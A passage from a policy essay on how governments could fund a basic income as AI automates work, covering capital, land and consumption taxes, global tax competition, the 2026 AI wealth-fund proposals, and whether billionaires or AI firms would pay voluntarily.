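Higher interest rates may be a bigger problem. Government forecasters expect faster productivity growth to raise interest rates by about as much as it raises economic growth. A one-percentage-point rise in rates would eventually add $323 billion a year to interest payments on today's debt, more than the $216 billion of extra revenue in the Yale projection.

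### Cash or free services

A government could provide a minimum as goods instead of money. Under universal basic services, it would provide necessities such as housing, food and health care for free.

Suppose a government wants everyone to have at least $50 worth of food a week, and delivering it costs $50 a person. If the government sends cash instead, and a person with no other income would spend half of it on food, it has to send $100 to be sure of the same result. So direct provision is the cheapest way to guarantee that people consume a particular thing. But most people would rather have $50 in cash than a $50 food parcel, because they could buy the same food or something they need more, such as a coat. Song proves both results in the model discussed earlier. The proof assumes that the state can supply food as cheaply as shops can, which may not be true, and that nobody resells the parcels.

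For food, clothes and other ordinary goods, cash looks better, since adults generally know what they lack.

 

Cash payments suit health care poorly because people's needs vary so much. A payment of $12,000 is more than a healthy person spends on medicine but far too little for somebody who needs a $100,000 drug. A government that buys treatment for everyone can also bargain for lower prices, as Egypt did for hepatitis C drugs. And if prices rise, people guaranteed treatment still receive it, while a fixed payment buys less.

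Housing is harder to settle. In Song's model, moving money from one person to another raises the price of land if the recipient would spend more of an extra dollar on land than the payer would. Landlords then collect part of the basic income. Free public housing avoids this only if the government adds homes, by building upwards or in new places. If it just rents existing flats, it competes with everyone else for the same land.

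Cash also leaves people free to decide how to spend their time. Some economists would pay it only to people who work. Korinek and Lockwood cite research finding that a work requirement makes sense only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work, such as a structure for the day, or benefits for others, such as political stability.

### What a fast-growing country gives up

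Fast growth may shrink the sacrifice that public provision requires, as optimists argue, but it also raises the return on whatever a government gives up. If machines can multiply by 30 percent a year, a dollar spent on food today could instead have become $13.79 worth of machines in ten years. At 3 percent, it would have become only $1.34.

Korinek and Lockwood's model of taxing capital suggests that a high return on capital is not in itself a reason to consume less of it each year. In their simplest version, people should consume about 4 percent of the capital each year, however fast it grows. In the version they consider most realistic, people care more about evening out their living standards over time. The best share is then about 2 percent if the capital doesn't grow at all and 11 percent if it can grow by 20 percent a year. The share rises because faster growth would make people in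 the future so much richer that an extra dollar does more good now.

That reasoning assumes that a country wants wealth so that its people can eventually consume it. A government that fears a rival may care more about matching the rival's strength than about living standards. For example, two countries might each start with 100 units of machines, which grow by 30 percent a year if nobody consumes anything. One reinvests everything. The other gives its people three units in the first year, and then either keeps giving three a year or raises the amount in proportion to its stock of machines.

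| After | Rival that reinvests everything | Country with a fixed payment | Country with a rising payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1,379 | 1,251 (9% behind) | 1,092 (21% behind) |
| 30 years | 262,000 | 236,000 (10% behind) | 130,000 (50% behind) |

With a fixed payment, the country never falls more than 10 percent behind its rival, because ten units of machines growing at 30 percent a year would produce the three units needed every year. At 3 percent growth, the same payment would use up all of the country's growth and leave it 59 percent behind after 30 years. So if growth is fast, the optimists are right that a country can afford a fixed minimum even when it has a rival, but the counter-argument is a serious objection to a minimum that rises with the economy.

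Even a 10 percent gap might frighten a government that expected a small lead in machines to decide a war. Rivals could limit the danger by agreeing to slow down together. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal by Larsen and others in which countries cap their production of robots and computing power, auction permits to companies, and pay out the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". The cap would reduce the military disadvantage of supporting people, and the auction would raise money to do it. Each country would still be tempted to build more machines in secret, so the agreement would need inspectors that all of them trusted.

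## Why governments may not tax the firms that gain

In the invented example above, a tax of about 30 percent on capital income replaced all the revenue from taxes on wages and also paid for a basic income. Such a tax could slow the growth that makes supporting people cheap, so a government has good reason to hesitate. If it went ahead, it might still fail, because companies can move their profits abroad and spend money on elections.

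### Who pays a tax on profits

When a government taxes a company's profits, people bear the cost through lower returns for shareholders, lower pay for workers or higher prices for customers. The Tax Policy Center's *Who bears the burden of the corporate income tax?* explains that American shareholders respond to the tax by investing some of their money abroad, which leaves American workers with less equipment. Those workers then produce and earn less.

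The centre estimates that about 60 percent of the tax falls on profits above what investors needed to make the investment worthwhile, and it assumes that shareholders bear all of that. It splits the rest evenly between investors and workers, so workers bear $20 of every $100 of tax. Official assumptions reported by the Mercatus Center imply that workers bear about $25 according to two congressional bodies and $18 according to the Treasury, but Mercatus thinks they bear more. Michel, in *Have We Learned Anything New About Who Pays the Corporate Tax?*, puts the workers' share at more than half and probably three quarters. *How does rent sharing affect the progressivity of the corporate income tax* points out that companies tend to share exceptional profits with their staff, so workers bear some of the tax on those profits too, which is one reason the lower figures could be wrong.

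How much a corporate tax rise hurts poor households depends on which workers lose earnings. *Corporate Tax Cuts, Firm Growth, and Workers’ Earnings* (Kennedy, Dobridge and colleagues, 2026) examines the American tax cut of 2017 by comparing firms of similar size in the same industry whose taxes changed by different amounts because of their legal form. Lower taxes led firms to invest more and hire more people, but highly paid workers got most of the increase in earnings. In the short run, 87 percent of the private income gains went to the richest tenth of people. If a tax rise works the same way in reverse, it would reduce investment but cost poor households little.

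Albrecht thinks AI would worsen the harm that taxing investors' profit does to workers, as long as people have jobs. In his earlier example, a firm pays $33 a year to use a $100 AI system, and $3 of that payment is the investors' profit. If the government takes half of the profit, investors need $6 before tax to keep $3, so the firm has to pay $36, or 9 percent more. If the firm can't raise its prices, the money comes out of wages. If the firm was spending $40 of each $100 of sales on machines, the increase leaves about $56 for wages instead of $60. If it was spending $80, the increase leaves about $13 instead of $20.

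In that last case, though, the missing $7 is the tax itself. If the government gave it to the workers, they would be as well off as before, apart from the output lost because firms bought fewer machines. A household without wages has no pay to lose, so it would gain if the government spent the tax on support. Albrecht therefore has a good argument against expecting owners to pay the whole tax, but a weaker one against using the tax to support people without work.

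### When machines build machines

In today's economy, less investment makes a country somewhat poorer but does not permanently slow its growth, which depends mainly on better technology. Trammell and Patel point out that this would change if robots could build more robots without workers. Growth would then depend on how much the robots' owners reinvested, so a tax that reduced reinvestment would slow growth permanently.

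Suppose the stock of machines grows 30 percent a year when owners reinvest all their income. If the government takes a fifth of that income and spends it on food and housing, the stock grows 24 percent a year instead. After 30 years, the untaxed economy has grown about 2,600-fold and the taxed one about 630-fold. The taxed economy is only about a quarter as large, but its people are still not poor. If the government pays for a fixed minimum, it can cut the tax rate as the economy grows, which avoids most of the loss.

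A government could avoid some of the loss by using the revenue from a tax on owners to buy shares for citizens. As much money as before could then go into new machines, provided citizens kept the shares and owners didn't respond by saving less.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) tests the claim that the tax base would shrink as soon as a government taxed it. When the supply of AI in its simulation can respond to the tax, output falls to about 78 percent of its untaxed level, but the government still collects 75 to 95 percent of what it would have raised without any response. These results depend on the simulation's assumption about how strongly AI companies react.

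### Taxes that leave investment alone

Economists distinguish the normal return on an investment, which is the minimum that would persuade someone to make it, from any profit above that. Taxing the normal return discourages investment, but taxing only the extra profit doesn't have to, because the investment would still be worth making.

A tax can raise money from profitable investments without lowering their rate of return if companies can immediately deduct everything they invest. Suppose the rate is 50 percent and a company spends $100 on a data centre. Its tax bill falls by $50, so the project costs it $50 after tax. If the data centre brings in $108 a year later, the company pays $54 in tax and keeps $54. That is an 8 percent return on its $50, the same rate it would have earned on $100 without the tax. If the data centre brings in $300 instead, the government receives $150 for the $50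 it gave up, as if it had bought a half share in the project.

Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing such profits heavily but warn that this is difficult in practice, because a large profit may only be the reward for taking a risk. Suppose ten companies each spend $100 trying to invent a better robot. Nine fail and one takes in $1,200, so together they make a $200 profit. A 50 percent tax on the winner's $1,100 profit takes $550, and an investor who had backed all ten would lose $350. If the government also refunded half of what the nine losers spent, it would collect $100 overall, half of the ten companies' combined profit. Voters might find it hard to accept $450 of refunds to failed robot companies.

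Land is easier to tax without doing harm, since owners can't move it abroad or produce less of it. Landlords already charge as much as tenants will pay, so they couldn't pass the tax on by raising rents. If every household in a country rented its home and paid $6,000 a year for the location, the government could tax away all of this land rent and give each household $6,000 back. Landowners would lose their income from land, and the government would have to separate the value of a plot from the value of the building or irrigation system on it.

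Trammell and Patel doubt that a land tax would raise enough. Even a tax that took everything earned by land and other natural resources would raise only about 5 percent of the world's income, while paying $12,000 to every American adult would take 10 percent of US output. They expect the resource share to rise a great deal only once solar panels and robot factories start to fill the world. A heavy land tax would also lower the value of homeowners' property, and homeowners are a large group of voters.

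A constant tax on consumption would also avoid discouraging investment, but Growiec and colleagues note that such taxes usually take a larger share of poorer people's income, because they spend more of it. Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing each person's spending, measured as income minus savings, at rates that rise with the amount spent. Trammell and Patel warn that if owners expected a later government to cut the rate, they could put off their spending until it did.

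Korinek and Lockwood would not tax robots or computing power for now. They compare such a tax to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution. They would tax AI services that consumers buy, such as chatbot subscriptions, but not AI that businesses use to make something else. A drug company, for example, could use the same model for research without paying the tax.

### A worldwide tax on capital

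Trammell and Patel nevertheless argue for taxing capital in every country, at rates that rise with wealth. They think this would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme under full automation. In the earlier example, a family that reinvested 90 percent of its income grew richer by 9 percent a year, while one that reinvested half grew richer by 5 percent. If both were taxed at the same rate, the first family's wealth would still grow faster. To prevent that, a government would have to tax the first family's wealth each year at a rate nearly 4 percentage points higher than the second's.

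They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidise small ones. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing it discourages saving less than taxing the living does. They also expect some of the usual objections to redistribution to weaken, because if machines did all the work, governments would no longer need to encourage effort by letting people keep large rewards.

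The tax would have to be global because machines could be moved abroad more easily than people. Suppose two countries have equal amounts of capital and one raises its tax, so investors put all their new money into the other. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much capital as the high-tax one in about eight years. At 30 percent, it takes about 18 months. Today, a factory also needs workers with the right skills, which limits where it can go. Robots could run a factory in an empty desert, in international waters or in space.

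Large countries can put pressure on tax havens now because most havens have small populations and therefore small economies. If production no longer needed workers, a country that attracted enough capital could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel admit that coordination would probably become harder just as it became more important. Their main hope is that AI could help governments monitor and enforce an agreement.

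Albrecht replies that even a perfect agreement would only stop investors from moving their money, and that they could still spend it instead of building machines. Patel said in his June 2026 interview that a wealth tax might start at half a percent and creep upwards, as income tax did, so investors would fear the later rates as well as the first. Trammell told Patel that it would probably be right to raise money through a broad tax and use it to buy shares for everyone. When Patel mentioned taxing land, Trammell added consumption. He also hoped there would be no populist proposal to seize a particular company just because voters had heard of it.

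Trammell and Patel want a much larger tax than material abundance requires, because their goal is to limit inequality. After output has doubled five times, providing everyone with a fixed minimum could cost about a third of 1 percent of output. Few owners would move a factory to avoid a tax that small, so a government acting alone could probably collect it. Capital flight is a much bigger problem for governments that need 10 or 20 percent of output, or that have to support people before the economy has grown.

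### Forty-five years of lower rates

Tax competition can leave every government with less revenue. Suppose two countries each have $100 of profits and tax them at 30 percent, collecting $30 each. If the first cuts its rate to 20 percent and attracts $70 of the second's profits, it collects $34 and the second collects only $9. The second can recover its lost profits by matching the cut, and each country then collects $20.

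Rates have fallen much as this example suggests. The average corporate tax rate around the world was 40.18 percent in 1980 and 23.58 percent in 2025, according to the Tax Foundation, an American research group. Most of the fall happened years ago. The OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics* (2025), which covers a different set of countries, gives averages of 28 percent in 2000, 21.7 percent in 2019 and 21.2 percent in 2025. Eight countries raised their top rates in 2025 and five cut them. France raised its rate by about ten percentage points, to 36.13 percent.

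Tax competition has cut corporate tax rates, but revenue hasn't fallen with them. Corporate taxes supplied an average of 17.8 percent of all tax revenue in 2022, up from 15.9 percent a year earlier, according to the OECD. The Tax Foundation says governments generally made up for lower rates by removing reliefs. Companies still report suspiciously high profits per employee in low-tax investment hubs, although the median fell by 18 percent between 2017 and 2022. But many of those companies were still tied to particular countries by their human workers and customers, and full automation would remove the tie to workers.

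### The minimum tax and the American exemption

In 2021, more than 140 countries agreed to rules for a minimum tax of 15 percent on the profits of large multinational companies. If a company reports $100 million of profit in a country with no corporate tax, the government of its home country can charge it $15 million. If the home government doesn't, other countries where the company operates can collect the money. This gives the low-tax country a reason to collect the tax itself, since another country probably will if it doesn't. Bermuda, the Bahamas and Bahrain, which had no general corporate tax, have all introduced a 15 percent tax on large multinationals.

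The United States did not adopt the global minimum tax rules. In 2025, Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied them to American companies. It dropped the plan that June after the other G7 members agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the parts that let foreign governments tax profits earned outside their borders. The wider group of countries accepted the exemption in January 2026. Bermuda can still charge an American company 15 percent on its profits there, but if it charges less, no other foreign government may collect the difference. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in the United States, which does have minimum taxes of its own.

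Countries that use AI but have no large AI companies face a harder problem, because most of the profits go to companies abroad. Some of these countries have introduced digital services taxes, which take a percentage of what a large technology company earns from local users, wherever it reports its profits. Canada planned to charge 3 percent. In June 2025, President Donald Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and Canada abandoned it two days later, just before the first payments were due. Britain kept its 2 percent tax when it reached a trade deal with the United States that May. American pressure doesn't always succeed, but even an ally now puts its trade with the United States at risk by imposing a small tax on American technology companies.

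### Voters and political money

Judging by opinion polls, voters are not the main obstacle. In early 2025, 63 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they wanted higher tax rates on large businesses and corporations, though the question wasn't about AI companies. Fortune reported in June 2026 that Americans were growing disillusioned with AI and with technology companies' plans for it, which suggests that a tax on those companies would not be unpopular.

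Even a popular tax can fail. In the autumn of 2025, French politicians debated the economist Gabriel Zucman's proposal for an annual minimum tax of 2 percent on fortunes of at least €100 million. In one poll, 86 percent of French respondents supported it. Prospect's *Gabriel Zucman* (2026) describes the fury of Bernard Arnault, the richest man in France. The National Assembly voted the tax down.

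AI companies and their investors have already put a lot of money into American politics. Leading the Future, a group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections in 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. The groups mainly fought over regulation, so this spending is not evidence of a campaign against taxes. But the industry could start one cheaply. At investors' mid-2026 valuation of $850 billion, a 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.5 billion, or 340 times what Leading the Future raised.

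### What politicians and AI companies proposed in 2026

Several politicians and AI companies proposed in 2026 that the public share in AI's profits. The table gives the terms they announced or that reporters described.

| Date | Proposal | Who would pay | How much | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 6 | OpenAI: a public wealth fund and higher taxes on capital | Companies and wealthy investors, through the taxes | No rates | The taxes would be; the way to pay for the fund was left open |
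| June 5 | Trump: public stakes in AI companies | AI companies | Not stated | Unclear |
| June 18 | Senator Bernie Sanders: a fund that owns half of each large AI company | Companies with over $200 million a year in AI receipts | 50 percent of their stock, once | Yes |
| June | Dario Amodei and Anthropic: income support if AI destroys many jobs | "Relevant companies" or people with capital gains | No rates | Yes |
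| July 2 (reported) | Sam Altman: a public stake in leading AI companies | Leading AI companies | 5 percent of their equity | Unclear |

By December 2026, Congress had not made any of them law.

OpenAI's paper suggested higher taxes on corporate income and large capital gains, as well as "taxes related to automated labor", according to Angelo (2026) in *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*. Its public wealth fund would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth, including people with no investments. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents these as ideas to start a conversation. By June 9, the company had received more than 400 responses, closed the inbox and begun choosing grant recipients, but it had not published a bill.

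Sanders previewed his plan in the Senate on June 1. Four days later, Trump said that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, telling reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution." He promised to meet the companies the following week. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the fullest account of this unlikely agreement between the two men. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) found no legal mechanism for the idea, although the government had taken stakes in Intel and IBM. In late August, the fund was still a proposal.

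Sanders's bill is the most precise of the five. The fund would hold about $7 trillion of shares, and a 5 percent annual dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commissioners would vote the shares and could block decisions they thought harmed the public. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI operations, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. A company that refused to hand over its shares would still owe them, plus a $1 million penalty.

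Taking shares instead of cash lets a government collect something from firms that don't yet make a profit. Anthropic's operating expenses exceeded its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a tax on its profits might have raised little, but its shares were worth a great deal because investors expected profits later. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites legal scholars who favour equity taxes on AI firms because such taxes create public ownership. Sanders's 5 percent dividend looks optimistic, however, because companies that spend everything they earn on computing can't also pay out 5 percent of their value each year. The fund would probably have to sell shares to make the payments.

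Even if the fund could pay $1,000 a year, that would be far less than people without wages would need. To give every adult $12,000 a year at the same rate of return, the fund would have to hold about $65 trillion, nine times its starting value. If AI companies grew that much, the fund would grow with them, which is the best argument for starting early.

A one-time tax on existing shares comes too late to discourage anyone from founding those companies, but it could discourage new investment unless investors believe the government won't repeat it. A start-up whose receipts later passed $200 million would presumably lose half of its stock too, so its founders would have good reason to start it in another country. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, whom Leddy quotes, objects that the government cannot regulate AI companies impartially while it owns part of them. He adds that Alaska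 and Norway built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders answers that AI companies built their products from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public has a claim to the proceeds. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects AI to bring very fast growth and very high inequality, making the gains harder to share than to produce. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he would fund a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. He also suggests universal capital accounts. Anthropic's own framework makes the response depend on unemployment.

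| Unemployment | What Anthropic would have the government do |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Let more people have capital accounts and let the accounts hold stakes in AI companies; pay for training and wage insurance; reward firms that keep workers |
| About 10% | Expand unemployment insurance; help the worst-hit industries and people short of necessities; encourage firms to replace workers gradually |
| Unprecedented | Find new tax revenue and share it through a basic income, public wealth funds or stakes in companies |

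The largest taxes therefore come last. This is sensible if nobody can tell how many jobs AI will replace, because a tax introduced too early could slow growth unnecessarily. But if Drago and Laine are right about workers' leverage, people would be demanding the tax when they had lost most of their power to insist on it. Unemployment could also stay low while pay fell. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* allows for this by telling governments to watch wages and labour's share of income as well as unemployment. It also acknowledges less certainty about the right answers in the most extreme case.

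*OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cited a Financial Times report on Altman's idea that AI companies give the government a 5 percent stake. It appeared two weeks after Sanders published his bill. If Altman's plan covered the same companies as the bill, the public would own about $700 billion of shares. At Sanders's 5 percent dividend, each American would get about $100 a year.

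### Why AI companies ask to be taxed

The companies may mean what they say. Altman proposed a fund of company shares in 2021, well before ChatGPT existed and before Congress showed much interest in AI companies. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* treats the wealth fund as a serious way to spread ownership when income goes mainly to those who "own the robots". Anthropic writes that voluntary action by companies can't replace a government response that holds them all to the same standard. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the release of dangerous models, which suggests that avoiding strict rules isn't his only aim.

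A less generous reading is that a small public stake protects the companies. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty in making a profit. If every American received a dividend from OpenAI, a law that cut its profits would also cut the dividend, and a government that owned shares might be reluctant to let the company fail. Tech Policy Press's *OpenAI's new industrial policy for the intelligence age is a policymercial* describes OpenAI's paper as marketing presented as policy proposals.

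Altman's numbers fit this reading better than his history does. In 2021, he wanted to tax large companies 2.5 percent of their value every year. A one-time 5 percent stake equals only two years of that tax. He reportedly suggested it just after a senator had asked for half. But 5 percent might be what he thought Congress could pass.

Outsiders can't know what the companies' leaders want, but even support meant only as a hedge could still lead to a tax. A company that fears losing half of its shares has a reason to support a law that takes 5 percent, even if it would rather pay nothing. That reason lasts only while the larger threat is credible, and Sanders's bill had little chance of passing in the Congress where it was introduced.

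## Whether wealthy owners would pay voluntarily

If governments do not tax the owners of AI and robots, households without an income will have to live on what those owners choose to give. Some optimists think that would be enough, because the owners would be so rich that they would hardly notice the cost.

### Why the very rich might give

Someone with $50,000 who gives away a tenth of it may have to cancel a holiday, while someone with $50 billion who does the same can still buy anything they could buy before. The calculation in which billionaires' wealth doubles 16 times relies on the same share being a smaller sacrifice for a richer person.

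In 2010, Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and the investor Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away at least half of one's wealth during life or in a will. More than 250 individuals, couples and families have signed it. *The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of the signers' letters. Their main reason for pledging was gratitude, but some also wrote that they had no better use for so much money.

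Charity also needs fewer willing people than a tax does. A tax has to win a majority in a legislature, but a single donor who was rich enough could pay for everyone. If each of the 935 American billionaires could afford it alone, and each had only a 1 percent chance of wanting to, the chance that at least one would pay is 99.99 percent. That assumes they decide independently, but in practice each might wait for somebody else to go first. Some billionaires have given away most of their wealth. Chuck Feeney, who made his money from duty-free shops, gave away his entire $8 billion fortune before he died. Forbes estimates that the investor George Soros has given away 76 percent of his wealth, according to Fortune (2026).

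Giving also improves donors' reputations. At a conference in April 2026, Forbes editor Randall Lane said of the world's billionaires, "Nobody likes them," and announced that the magazine would track how much each of them gives away, according to Good Good Good's *Forbes announces 'True Net Worth' to track how much billionaires give away* (2026). Rich people might start competing over how much they give instead of how much they own. French Gates told Fortune (2026) that anyone newly rich from technology companies' share sales should "commit now to giving at least half of it away".

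### What billionaires give now

Tax returns are better evidence of giving than donors' announcements. *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* (Balkir, Saez and colleagues, 2025) matched Forbes's list of the 400 richest Americans to their tax records. From 2018 to 2020, this group gave 0.6 percent of its wealth to charity each year, or about $52 million per person, from fortunes that averaged $8 billion.

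By this evidence, the very rich are more generous than other people. They gave 11.4 percent of their income, counting as income their share of the profits their companies kept. Americans as a whole gave 1.5 percent of their income and 0.3 percent of their wealth. But the rate at which the very rich give does little to reduce a fortune. If a fortune grows by 7 percent a year before gifts and its owner gives away 0.6 percent of it each year, it doubles in about 11 years.

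A few donors account for much of the money. An undated Graphic Online reprint of a Forbes article reports that the richest Americans' lifetime giving equals 4.6 percent of their wealth, down from 5 percent a year earlier. Forty percent of them have given away less than 1 percent. Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page, together worth more than $1 trillion, are not among the 25 largest lifetime donors, according to ProPakistani (2026).

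Billionaires' convictions can lead them to give or to hold back. Musk has signed the Giving Pledge, but he objects to some donations that other people admire. In June 2026, Fortune reported his opinion that MacKenzie Scott's donation of $26 billion of her fortune "sadly" made the world a worse place.

### The Giving Pledge after 15 years

In 2010, 57 American individuals, couples and families signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or in their wills. Of these, 32 are living and still billionaires, and Collins and colleagues estimate that they have given away an average of 17.8 percent of their wealth. Only one couple, John and Laura Arnold, has passed half, with $4.76 billion given and $2.93 billion left. The others could still do so in their wills, so the 22 signers who have died are a fairer test. Eight of them gave away at least half.

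The 17.8 percent figure understates the share of their wealth that early givers gave away. Collins and colleagues divide a signer's gifts by the sum of those gifts and the signer's current wealth. The 32 signers' combined wealth has grown by 283 percent since 2010. If somebody with $1 billion had given away half of it that year and the rest had grown at the same rate, they would now have about $1.9 billion. By this measure, they would have given away only 21 percent. But they would also be nearly twice as rich as before the gift, which supports the claim that giving costs the very rich little.

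The Chronicle of Philanthropy quotes a defence of the pledge as "mobilizing billions toward global challenges", and the 2010 signers have indeed given about $206 billion. About 80 percent of it went to private foundations, which are charities that a donor or the donor's family usually controls. A foundation can invest the money and spend it over many years, so it reaches working charities slowly. American law requires foundations to pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year, and those set up by the living 2010 signers paid out a median of 9.2 percent in 2023.

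Little of this giving goes towards the living costs of people without an income. Wealthy donors favour universities, hospitals and museums, and at least 24 of the 57 original signers gave most of their donations to institutions they had founded themselves. The largest recent American gifts follow this pattern. Phil Knight, the founder of Nike, and his wife Penny plan to give $2 billion to a cancer institute in Oregon, according to Fortune (2026). The gift could do enormous good if it leads to a cure, but it would not cover people's living costs. The Gates Foundation is unusual in concentrating on global health and poverty, and it plans to spend $9 billion to $10 billion a year until it closes in 2045.

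### The price of ending extreme poverty

In the earlier example of a growing economy, a guaranteed minimum took about 0.3 percent of output after five doublings. Optimists expect people to pay such a small share willingly. Nearly ending extreme poverty would cost about the same share of world output today, so people's current behavior can already test that expectation.

The estimate comes from *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025), which covers 23 countries where half of the world's poor live and defines extreme poverty as living on less than $2.15 a day. A donor who knew everyone's income could give a person living on $1.50 a day exactly the missing 65 cents. But donors have to rely on clues such as what a house is made of. If two neighbours have thatched roofs and one lives on $1.50 and the other on $2.10, a donor who can see only the roofs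 has to give both of them 65 cents to be sure of giving the poorer one enough. That costs $1.30, although together they are only 70 cents short.

Because of this uncertainty, the payments would cost 5.5 times as much as the income gap they would close. Cutting the extreme poverty rate in these countries from 12 percent to 1 percent would cost $170 billion a year. The worldwide figure is about $318 billion, according to Levitt (2026) in *What a Moonshot to End Extreme Poverty Would Cost*, or a seventh of what the world spends on alcoholic drinks.

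American billionaires' combined wealth grew by about $1.4 trillion in 2025, an exceptional year. They could have paid the whole bill and still finished the year about $1.1 trillion richer. But the bill equals 3.9 percent of their $8.1 trillion in wealth, more than six times the share the richest 400 gave annually in the tax data. If their investments earned 4 percent a year, the payments would use up nearly all of that return. The cost is already small compared with world income, but it is not yet trivial for American billionaires acting alone.

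They would not have to act alone, however. Individuals in the United States gave $392 billion to charity in 2024, more than enough to cover the cost, but most of it went to other causes. This is the most worrying part of the evidence for anyone who hopes that abundance will take care of the poor, because people who have money and are willing to give it away may still not give it to those who need it most.

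Governments have not paid the $318 billion either, and the Trump administration has cut American spending on development abroad. People may care less about strangers in distant countries, in which case this record is weaker evidence of whether billionaires would let their own neighbours go hungry. Rich countries spend far more than 0.3 percent of their output on citizens who cannot work, but they raise that money through taxes.

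Ending extreme poverty is also a much smaller task than providing material abundance. Two adults who each live on $2.15 a day have about $1,570 a year between them. The household in the earlier example would need $8,400 even after most prices had fallen by 90 percent.

### What AI companies and their founders have promised

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies bind themselves to share very large profits. Before anyone knew which company would succeed, each would sign a contract to give away part of any profits above a threshold such as 1 percent of world output. If world output were $120 trillion, the threshold would be $1.2 trillion. A company that had promised 20 percent of profits above that and made $2.2 trillion in profit would owe $200 billion.

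Signing would cost a company almost nothing today, because no company earns nearly that much. Even so, no leading AI company has publicly signed such a contract.

OpenAI once made a similar promise. In 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI dropped the cap when it reorganised in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, instead received a stake of about 26 percent, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the company's value grew more than tenfold. This may be a better deal for the public, since the shares are valuable even if OpenAI never makes extraordinary profits. But the change also shows that a company can renegotiate a promise to share future profits before it has earned them.

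The foundation's stake is the firmest commitment so far, because a charity has a legal duty to use its assets for its mission. That mission is to make sure advanced AI benefits all of humanity, which doesn't oblige the foundation to pay anyone an income. It said it would start by spending $25 billion on health and protecting society from the risks of AI. If it paid out 5 percent of its $130 billion stake every year, divided evenly among American adults, each would get about $24 a year.

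Anthropic's founders have made a larger promise relative to their wealth. Dario Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. If they owned 10 percent of a company worth $1.5 trillion, the pledge would come to $120 billion, enough to nearly end extreme poverty for about four and a half months. The essay describes a pledge rather than a contract, so the giving depends on the founders keeping their word.

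According to *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026), President Trump told reporters on June 10, 2026, that AI companies would probably agree to give something back and that "the public will become very rich". On the same day, Anthropic promised $200 million for research on economic policies and $150 million for fellowships that help people early in their careers spread the benefits of AI to American communities. The $350 million total is about three days of Anthropic's revenue at its second-quarter rate, or $1.30 for each American adult. Anthropic didn't present the money as a substitute for people's incomes, and it said it was willing to help fund the government policies it recommended.

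| Commitment | Is it binding? | Must it support household incomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | It would be, but no leading company has publicly signed | Only if the contract said so |
| OpenAI Foundation's shares | Yes, the foundation owns them and must use them for its mission | No |
| Anthropic co-founders' 80 percent | No known contract enforces it | No |
| Anthropic's $350 million | It is a public commitment, with no published contract | No, it pays for research and fellowships |

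### Whether firms would pay people to be customers

Even selfish owners might support people without jobs if their companies needed customers. But *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that what is good for all companies together can be a bad deal for each one.

In a simple version, ten firms sell similar goods and each employs one worker for $100 a day. AI could do the job for $70, saving the firm $30. A worker who loses their job spends $50 less a day on the ten firms' goods, so each firm loses $5 of sales. The table shows how one firm's daily profit changes.

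| | Other nine firms keep their workers | Other nine firms replace their workers |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its worker | $0 | −$45 |
| This firm replaces its worker | +$25 | −$20 |

Whatever the others do, each firm is $25 better off if it replaces its worker, because it keeps the whole saving and bears only a tenth of the resulting loss in demand. But if all ten do it, each ends up $20 worse off than at the start. All ten owners might understand this and still automate, because any firm that broke an agreement not to would gain $25. With more competitors, each firm would bear an even smaller share of the damage it causes.

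The same problem prevents firms from giving money to their customers. If one firm gives workers $1 of its profit and they spend half of it on the ten firms' goods, only 5 cents comes back to the giver. Even a firm that owned the whole market would get back only 50 cents. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore find that no firm would share its profits voluntarily. They propose a tax on each job a firm automates, equal to the harm that automating the job does to the firm's rivals. The tax would be $45 in this example, enough to stop the firms from replacing anyone.

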